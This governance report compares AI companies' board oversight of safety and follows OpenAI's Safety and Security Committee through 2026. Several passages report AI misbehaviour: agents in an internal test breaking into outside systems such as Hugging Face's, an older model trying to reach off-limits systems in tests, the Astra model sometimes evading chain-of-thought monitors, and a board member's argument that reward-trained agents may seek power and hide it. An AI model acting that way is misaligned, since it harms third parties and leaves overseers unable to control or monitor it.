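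OpenAI also argued that Musk had sued too late. A claim for breach of charitable trust had to be brought within three years, so his claim must have arisen, or he must first have been able to know about it, after about August 2021. Musk argued that the breach was not complete until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI, by his account, removed its profit caps. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit business in 2019. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, twice declined to settle the question before trial because it depended on disputed facts.

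On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it immediately and dismissed the claims.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Altman had misled the old board. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the verdict was "not a technical decision" and told reporters that jurors had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Savitt's account goes beyond the verdict form. Molo said, more accurately, that there was no finding on breach of trust. He was also confident that Musk would have won, but that is equally untested.

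Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes his argument that the ruling sets a precedent for people "to loot charities". Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer.

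### Who can enforce the mission

The verdict does not rule out every suit by a donor, but it shows how hard such suits can be to time. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages, from the capped-profit company of 2019 to the PBC of 2025. A donor who sues after the first stage may have little harm to show, but may be too late by the time the change is obvious. Musk had also asked California for relator status, which would have let him sue in the attorney general's name, but Bonta's office refused.

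Shareholders can enforce the safety rule somewhat more easily than before because it is in the PBC's founding certificate. Whitmer thinks that a group holding at least 2% of the shares could sue if directors put profit ahead of safety, and that such a suit would now be more likely to succeed. But 2% of OpenAI was worth $10 billion at completion. Few people can assemble such a stake, and those who can would usually lose money if a release were delayed.

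This leaves the attorneys general as the main outside enforcers. They had authority over the charity before 2025, but they now also have specific promises to enforce and regular meetings to ask about them. If the SSC allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle sue the Foundation's directors for betraying the mission. Bonta's office can also bring disputes under the memorandum to a state court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end it without the office's written consent.

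Like the 2023 board, the two attorneys general rely on OpenAI for information. In the memorandum, Bonta's office stated that it was "solely relying" on information and representations from OpenAI, and its decision not to object was conditional on OpenAI having omitted no material facts. The two offices can ask questions every quarter, but they have no seat on the SSC and no automatic right to see its decisions. Not For Private Gain has urged them to require a written record of the committee's reasoning at the time of each important decision. Without one, an attorney general who suspected that the committee had given in to commercial pressure would have to reconstruct its reasoning after the model was in use.

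## How other AI companies have arranged board oversight of safety

OpenAI ended up with a committee that can halt a release. The committee is part of a charity that shares most of its directors with the business. Among other AI developers, Google tried outside advisers, Anthropic gave a small group of trustees the right to choose most of its directors, and Meta and xAI each have a founder who controls the votes that elect the board.

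### Google's failed attempts

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics board that DeepMind's founders had asked for, but it never disclosed who sat on it. The founders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal status. One of their ideas was a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks, and that a panel mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

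DeepMind's founders were asking for independence from Google when it already owned and funded their company, so Google had little reason to agree. OpenAI and Anthropic were in a stronger position because they wrote their unusual terms into documents that investors had to accept before putting money in.

In March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was supposed to meet four times that year to discuss the ethics of Google's AI work. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

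The council could only have given advice, so Google lost no real check on its decisions. But employees had forced out a group of overseers, for reasons unrelated to money, more than four years before OpenAI's staff did something similar.

### How Anthropic's trust works

Anthropic, the rival that OpenAI's old directors briefly discussed merging with, is a Delaware public benefit corporation. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out, this form does not make directors accountable to the public, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore created a new stockholder with no interest in profit.

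The arrangement has four steps:

1. Anthropic issued a special class of stock, Class T, to a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The stock's main right is to elect and remove certain directors.
2. Up to five trustees, who own no part of Anthropic, decide how to vote that stock.
3. The number of directors they elect rose in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money.
4. Those directors join the ordinary board, which appoints and supervises the chief executive.

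Anthropic's first investment documents, in 2021, already included an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, called the Long-Term Benefit Committee. Anthropic issued the Class T stock in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three lawyers who helped draft that year's terms, is the main source for them here. At first the trustees could elect one of five directors, then two, and then three. The board has since grown to seven directors, of whom the trustees can elect four.

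Most trusts exist for particular people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust" with no such beneficiaries. Anthropic can enforce it, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough. People whom a dangerous model might harm cannot, and the same gap exists in a PBC.

The trustees have better rights to information than OpenAI's outside directors seem to have used in 2023. They can request anything reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic can refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. Anthropic must also warn them before certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous reading of the company's charter, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and a transfer of most of the shares.

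Sources disagree about what the trustees can do with a warning. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions. Anthropic and its lawyers have described terms that give the trustees notice but not a veto, and loops assumes that the trustees would have to stop an action through the directors they choose. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management.

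Suppose the trustees learn on a Monday that Anthropic will release a model on Friday, and they think the model is dangerous. They can ask for the test results and tell the directors their concerns. If the directors disagree, the trustees can start replacing them, and the new directors can then vote to hold the release, but all of this would have to happen in four days. The trust's main actuator is its power to choose directors, which suits slow problems, such as a board that has stopped taking safety seriously, but is poorly suited to a single launch. Anthropic seems to have intended this, since it expected the trust to deal with "long-range issues" such as whether leaders have good reasons to test future models carefully.

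### Who has sat on the trust and the board

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl and Neil "Buddy" Shah, who both ran global health or development charities; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees have since chosen their own successors in consultation with the company. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew.

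Only Shah, the chair, remains from that group. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October. The fifth place is vacant. Kahn (2026) reports that it opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left the trust to become an Anthropic executive. He had been a trustee for about seven months.

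Anthropic's trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, but a trustee who hopes for a job there could hurt their chances by annoying its managers. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar went easy on Anthropic while he was a trustee, but a waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for the company would reduce the problem.

Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the current four is known mainly for safety work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That describes its members fairly, but most of their job is choosing directors, and people with long experience of running institutions may be better at that than researchers.

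In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority of its board. The trust's other appointees were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Jay Kreps, a technology executive. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who also chairs the board; and the investor Yasmin Razavi.

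Kreps resigned in May, and by late October the trustees had not replaced him, leaving three trust-appointed directors on a board of six. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. If the board had split between the trust's directors and the others, he would have decided the matter. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat. They may have been slow because they expected no dispute, but an overseer whose only strong power is to appoint directors ought to use it promptly.

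There is no well-known case of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust opposing the company's management. Trustees may have changed decisions privately, or they may never have disagreed with one. Outsiders therefore don't know how the trust would behave in a serious conflict, or whether Anthropic's staff and investors would accept the result.

### What the share sale changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq exchange. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out how it divided its votes among five classes of stock before the sale.

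| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
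| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's general vote elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose, so the founders can fill those seats without anyone else's support. If most of the founders cannot agree, their share of the vote follows that of the Class A holders. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders lose their share of the vote once fewer than three of the seven have remained at the company for 90 days. Anthropic told investors that Class A holders generally would not be able to affect any vote.

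The trust also has less control over one of its four seats, that of the "designated" director. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, a nominating committee of the board can refuse if the trustees want to appoint this director, or remove them without alleging misconduct. The committee can then put the question to Anthropic's employees.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that Daniela Amodei sits on Anthropic's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies controlled by a single holder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. That power therefore allowed Amodei, a senior manager, to join the committee that can challenge the trust's choice of directors. In a dispute, the trustees could count on choosing three directors and the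 founders another three, while the choice of the seventh might depend on the staff.

OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in November 2023 and got their way by threatening to leave. Anthropic has given its employees a formal say on one narrow question, which may be healthier than leaving them to make such threats. But many Anthropic employees own stock in the company, and the worry about amoral drift applies to them as much as it did to OpenAI's staff, so they might side with a director who favoured faster growth.

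**Overriding the trust.** Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it. Under the 2023 terms, the trustees could change it by agreement with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its majority, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also change it without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority would grow over time, but Anthropic did not publish the figures.

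*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that if stockholders can overrule the trust, it may be unable to do anything they dislike, and that Anthropic had not publicly demonstrated otherwise. When loops read the charter in October 2026, it gave stockholders no way to override the trust without the trust's agreement. Any such rule would have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement that might limit how the trustees choose directors was not public either.

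The founders' new share probably matters here too. If an override took 75% of the general vote (an invented threshold), outside investors, who have at most 49.9%, could never manage it alone, and the founders would need about half of the remaining votes. If the old rule survived the listing in this form, investors became much less able to override the trust and the founders somewhat more able. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, used a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

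Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has taken more than 35 medicines through development and approval, so he has useful experience of waiting for evidence before selling a product. The committee's powers are less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that he had not seen any explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model. The directors could presumably halt a release under their general authority, as OpenAI's could in 2023, but an unwritten procedure would be hard to use quickly.

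They would also face financial pressure. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September 2026. The share sale left it with about $117 billion to help pay. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, both without general votes, but Google also supplies computing power and finance under contract. Such contracts give suppliers some leverage, though Zinner cautions that having these rights does not prove that suppliers use them to press Anthropic. Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but it still influenced the outcome of the board crisis.

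### Boards under a controlling founder

Elon Musk set up xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, as a Nevada public benefit corporation in 2023. In August 2025 CNBC reported that xAI had given up that status by May 2024 without announcing it. Musk filed *Musk v. Altman* in August 2024, three months after that date. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026.

A company can usually drop its public benefit corporation (PBC) status by a stockholder vote, so a person who controls the votes can decide how long the status lasts. Since SpaceX acquired xAI, SpaceX's directors have had final authority over Grok's safety as well as over rockets and satellites, and Musk controls most of the votes that elect them.

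At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive. He owns about 13% of the company but has roughly 60% of the votes, because he holds a class of stock with ten votes per share. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 also had more than one class of stock.

Meta's directors have the same legal powers as any Delaware board, including the power to hold back a model or dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive. But he could then use his votes to replace them with people who would reinstate him. Altman's reinstatement took four days of pressure from OpenAI's staff and investors, while a controlling founder could lawfully undo a dismissal alone. The directors of such a company have authority over the founder only as long as the founder accepts it, though they can still advise, ask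 for information and resign in protest, and the founder may well listen.

Outsiders can partly change this. When the US Federal Trade Commission settled a privacy case with Facebook for $5 billion in 2019, it required the board to have an independent privacy committee whose members Zuckerberg could not remove on his own. No regulator has imposed a similar committee for AI safety at Meta. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general are the nearest equivalent.

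Anthropic's founders also have a majority of the general vote, but that vote fills only three of the seven board seats. If the board dismissed Dario Amodei, the founders could not replace the directors appointed by the trust to bring him back. On paper, this is the biggest difference between Anthropic and Meta.

### What twelve companies put in writing

Since 2024, many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for finding and limiting catastrophic risks. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI compared twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each company a percentage score for each criterion, with reasons and quotations.

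Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the South Korean company Naver scored in between, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
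| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Board oversight is part of governance, the area where median practice falls furthest short of the best available. This is mildly encouraging, because companies could borrow most of what they need from each other and from older industries. Stelling and colleagues found little independent oversight. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, in which staff check whether their colleagues follow the rules. A board without either has to rely on the managers who are trying to launch the product, as Boeing's did.

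The frameworks were also vague about the limits a board would enforce. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure them. The frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final say or a veto. A director who wanted to stop a release would struggle to show that the release had broken a rule.

These scores measure written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ. OpenAI had the DSB, for example, but GPT-4 still reached users in India without its review. The scores also reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a careless company with a thorough document would score better than a careful one that writes little down. Written commitments still have some force, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own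 framework, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

### Sight, power and security of tenure

The designs differ most in how close the overseer is to an individual release, and in who can get rid of the overseer.

| Overseer | What it sees | What it can do short of dismissing the chief executive | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's 2019 council | What Google chose to present | Give advice | Google |
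| Anthropic's trust | Most information it requests, and notice of some major actions | Give advice and replace directors, with one seat open to challenge | The trustees choose their own successors, but a supermajority of stockholders could override the trust under the 2023 terms |
| Anthropic's board | Reports from managers and from its safety and risk committee | Order a hold, with no known set procedure | The trust for four seats, subject to the challenge on one, and normally the founders for three |
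| OpenAI's SSC | Safety information, and what the business's directors receive | Require safeguards or halt a release | The Foundation's board can replace its members |
| Meta's board | Reports from managers | Order a hold, if Zuckerberg accepts it | Zuckerberg |

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the most precise form of control, the power to halt a release, but its members depend on a board whose directors nearly all have duties to the business as well. Anthropic's trustees are harder for managers or investors to remove, but they have to act through other people. Anthropic could come closer to combining these advantages, without changing its share structure, if its board gave the safety and risk committee written power to halt a release and required every safety review to go to the trustees as well.

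## OpenAI's safety committee in practice, 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has had the power to delay releases since September 2024, but for a long time outsiders did not know whether it had ever done so. In late 2025 its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to say, citing the confidentiality of the committee's proceedings (Fortune, 2025). He answered about six months later, when he testified in *Musk v. Altman*.

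### Two requested delays

Kolter told the court on 12 May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before a final review. He testified that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, highlighted these answers in a September assessment.

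Kolter's sworn testimony is the clearest public evidence that the committee has used its power, and it is fairly good evidence because he chairs the committee. But the coalition could not find out when or why the committee asked for the delays. The testimony would fit either a three-day wait for a missing test result or a three-month hold on a major product. The requests could also predate the October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, because the committee already had the power before them.

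Kolter described the committee as making requests rather than giving orders. If managers agreed each time, the committee never had to find out whether they would obey an order they disliked. The lack of conflict may mean that managers take the committee seriously, or that it has asked only for things they could easily give.

Kolter's mention of a "final review" may matter more than the number of delays. It suggests that models normally need the committee's review before release, which would make the committee a passive control. But he may have meant a review by staff, and the contract that could settle the question is still unpublished.

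### An incident before any release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in an internal test had entered outside computer systems without permission, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI (2026) announced a review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". It said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls, which were slowing its research. It also promised to take the finished review to the committee and to the staff's Safety Advisory Group. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that an OpenAI post on 25 July also mentioned the committee's involvement.

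The committee therefore heard a good deal after the incident, but it is unclear what it had heard before. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI employees noticed odd behaviour among the agents as early as May. On 27 June staff connected suspicious activity with the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". They resumed testing on 7 July after repairing a related fault. Any of these events might have justified briefing the committee, but there is no public evidence that anyone did.

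The committee could hardly have learned about the intrusion itself much sooner, because OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors had not run on the tests. A committee that relies on briefings cannot learn of a problem until managers notice it, so gaps in the company's monitoring also limit what the committee knows.

The incident also showed a limit of the committee's best-known power, halting releases, because the most capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The committee's remit also covers development, and it can require safeguards, so it could presumably have demanded stricter conditions for internal tests. But members would have had to know that the tests needed them, and no launch was planned that would have drawn their attention to the model.

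OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day. The committee apparently published nothing of its own. Its oversight of the review was potentially awkward because, if members had known about the earlier warnings, their own response also needed reviewing.

### Did OpenAI disband its preparedness team?

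The committee depends on the staff who test models for dangerous abilities. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work, called Preparedness, at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who told The Next Web, a technology site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

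Neither side disputes that OpenAI gave responsibility for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a Preparedness team. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain does. The Next Web conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report.

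The arrangement matters to the directors because a model's capabilities may be more dangerous together than its separate scores suggest. If each specialist reports on one subject, somebody has to combine the results before they reach the committee. The Safety Advisory Group may do this, but it is unclear whether the reorganisation changed the reports it receives.

*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the restructuring, states as fact that the team was dissolved just before the Hugging Face incident. The *Financial Times* dated the dissolution to after the incident, and OpenAI denies that the team was dissolved.

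### Astra's pause and release

On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

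OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said it believed its safeguards were enough for release. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first announcement.

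OpenAI did not mention the SSC in *Path to Astra* or in the *Safety overview* (2026) that it published on the day of the release. The committee evidently did not block the release, and it probably gave Astra a final review if such reviews are routine. But outsiders cannot tell whether it voted to approve the release, decided not to object, or requested changes that managers then made.

Outsiders also cannot tell who ordered the pause. Fortune reported that OpenAI had already committed, in its Preparedness Framework, to pausing development when a model reached the Critical threshold. Managers may have followed that rule on their own. The committee may have insisted on the pause, or may only have heard about it.

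Anyone reviewing Astra faced a difficult judgement. In OpenAI's tests, the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, which OpenAI based on the summer incident, the older model without its usual safeguards tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of runs, while Astra never did.

However, Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write down while working, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The reviewers therefore had to weigh Astra's better behaviour in tests against a reduced ability to notice bad behaviour later.

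They also had no detailed standard for a Critical model. OpenAI had last revised the Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and had left the safeguards for this level to a future update, which was supposed to come before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was working on a new version. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI gave Astra its rating without finishing the update.

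OpenAI was therefore choosing the safeguards at about the same time as it was judging whether they were good enough. The safeguards may well have been adequate, but a committee can more easily enforce a limit that managers agreed to before they had a product waiting for release.

### What critics could confirm

Not For Private Gain compared the public evidence with 20 commitments that OpenAI had made to the attorneys general. It rated five as plainly compliant and presumed compliance with another eight, mostly because it saw no public evidence to the contrary. It considered three potentially noncompliant, one partly compliant and one uncertain, and could not yet judge the remaining two. The ratings below are the most relevant to the committee.

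| Commitment | Coalition's rating | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| The SSC can require safeguards or halt a release | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about two requested delays |
| The SSC has a contractual right of approval | Presumed compliant | None, and the contract is unpublished |
| The SSC's chair can observe the business's board meetings | Presumed compliant | None |
| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | None beyond the rule in the company's charter |
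| The business gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Potentially noncompliant | Staff for grant-making, but none known for oversight |
| The nonprofit appoints the business's directors | Compliant | Two appointments in July 2026 |

The summer's incidents led the coalition to doubt that directors were putting the mission first. That inference is weak without a record of the directors' reasoning, since an honest mistake can cause an accident as easily as a preference for profit can.

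The coalition's complaint about staff is stronger. It found no sign that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee's part-time directors oversee the business. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to safety research. Taylor replied that it was a "grantmaking organization", and that the business was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is an odd description of a structure in which the nonprofit is supposed to check the business, even though a committee does not need its own researchers to question other people's work.

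The critics also question the directors' outside interests. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. *OpenAI Report Card* cites trial documents showing that Adam D'Angelo, a founding member of the SSC, held equity in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. A supplier such as Cerebras generally gains when its customer grows, but the holding does not show that D'Angelo favoured faster releases.

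In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the Preparedness Framework. The new policy mostly covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, makes consulting outside experts optional and leaves out the promise to stop development at the Critical level. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new policy, but the committee may be the main body able to insist on the Preparedness Framework's stricter terms.

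The coalition could not yet judge two commitments: a first annual report on the mission, due in the autumn, and a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI met the commitment on the director within days.

### Paul Christiano's two jobs

On 9 September OpenAI announced the appointment of Paul Christiano, who from 2017 to 2021 had led its research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The OpenAI Foundation gave him full seats only on its own board and the SSC, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the business's board too. He and Kolter are therefore the two committee members who owe no duty to the business's investors. *OpenAI Report Card* says the appointment met the attorneys general's condition but suggests that OpenAI may have made it partly for publicity.

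Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. Together, these imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. He cautioned that his estimates express his own beliefs rather than the output of a precise model.

He argued that companies may soon automate AI research, so that improved AI systems produce further improvements very quickly. He also argued that companies train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which might teach the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents showed that this was more than theoretical.

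Christiano did not think OpenAI or the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that joining the committee was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members took the issue. He wanted people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's proceedings are confidential, so it is hard to judge by that standard.

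Christiano also kept his government job as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US body that evaluates advanced AI models. He will recuse himself there from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of AI models, including those of OpenAI's competitors. These announced recusals stop him from judging OpenAI for the government while helping to direct it, but they also keep one of the government's leading experts out of its evaluations. They do not limit his work on the SSC, where he can review OpenAI's models like any other member.

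### Three researchers and a letter to the committee

In early October OpenAI confirmed it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and that talking to METR was his job.

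Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking a story to The Information about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the story had damaged their own effort to get several companies to limit such designs.

Each also answered a more specific suspicion. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and the letter explained that the company was still developing its policies during that work. Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes.

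Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the investigation or the policies. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting confidential information, and people who work on safety can break the rules like anyone else. But breaking a rule that was unclear at the time would be a poor reason to dismiss someone suddenly.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could affect the feedback the committee receives. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on an investigation that the SSC was overseeing. Balesni said he had discussed his work on monitoring with board members, so some directors may have had information from outside the usual reports. The three worried that their former colleagues were now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside experts. If so, the directors would receive fewer warnings.

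Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to bring in outside auditors as it had promised, preserve its ability to monitor advanced models, and set clear rules for working with other safety organisations. They also wanted the letter to circulate widely inside the company. It is unclear whether the committee replied or had any part in the decision to dismiss them. The committee could examine the investigation without taking sides and ask the remaining safety staff whether they still felt able to report problems.

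The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. But on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI said that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

Sam Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agreed that it did not meet the promise, but praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for running the programme at all.

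*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw that someone could exploit. The delay would barely weaken the committee's oversight if assessors gave its members their findings straight away.

### Employees who want to slow down

Some OpenAI employees are now pushing for more caution. Korbak and colleagues count 394 who signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition that popularised Wang's term "pacing". By August the company was also using the word, citing its two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing model development".

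The petition has about half as many signatures as the employees' letter of November 2023 and comes from a much larger company, so it may not represent most employees. It also doesn't show how many signatories would risk their jobs over it.

Financial self-interest explains the petition less easily than it does the 2023 letter. Slower development would probably reduce the value of employees' equity, at least in the short term, though some signatories may think a serious accident would cost them more than a delay.

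Their concerns extended to unreleased models. In November 2026, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. The report does not establish how many people held each view. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

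Employees were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic pointed out that this would not make a model safe, as the summer's incident had already suggested. It would also make the SSC's power to halt releases less useful, since that power would not cover models kept internal. The committee would need regular information about how OpenAI uses its models internally and would have to be willing to restrict that use.

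If the committee blocked a major model on safety grounds in 2026, some employees might support it, whereas in 2023 employees were almost united against the directors. A divided staff would make the order easier to sustain, although the committee would still be relying on employees to agree with it.

### Investigations and a possible share sale

As of early December 2026, the SSC is not publicly known to have vetoed a release. It may have done so privately, or delays and requests for information may have made a veto unnecessary. Outsiders cannot see the committee's minutes or the briefings it receives.

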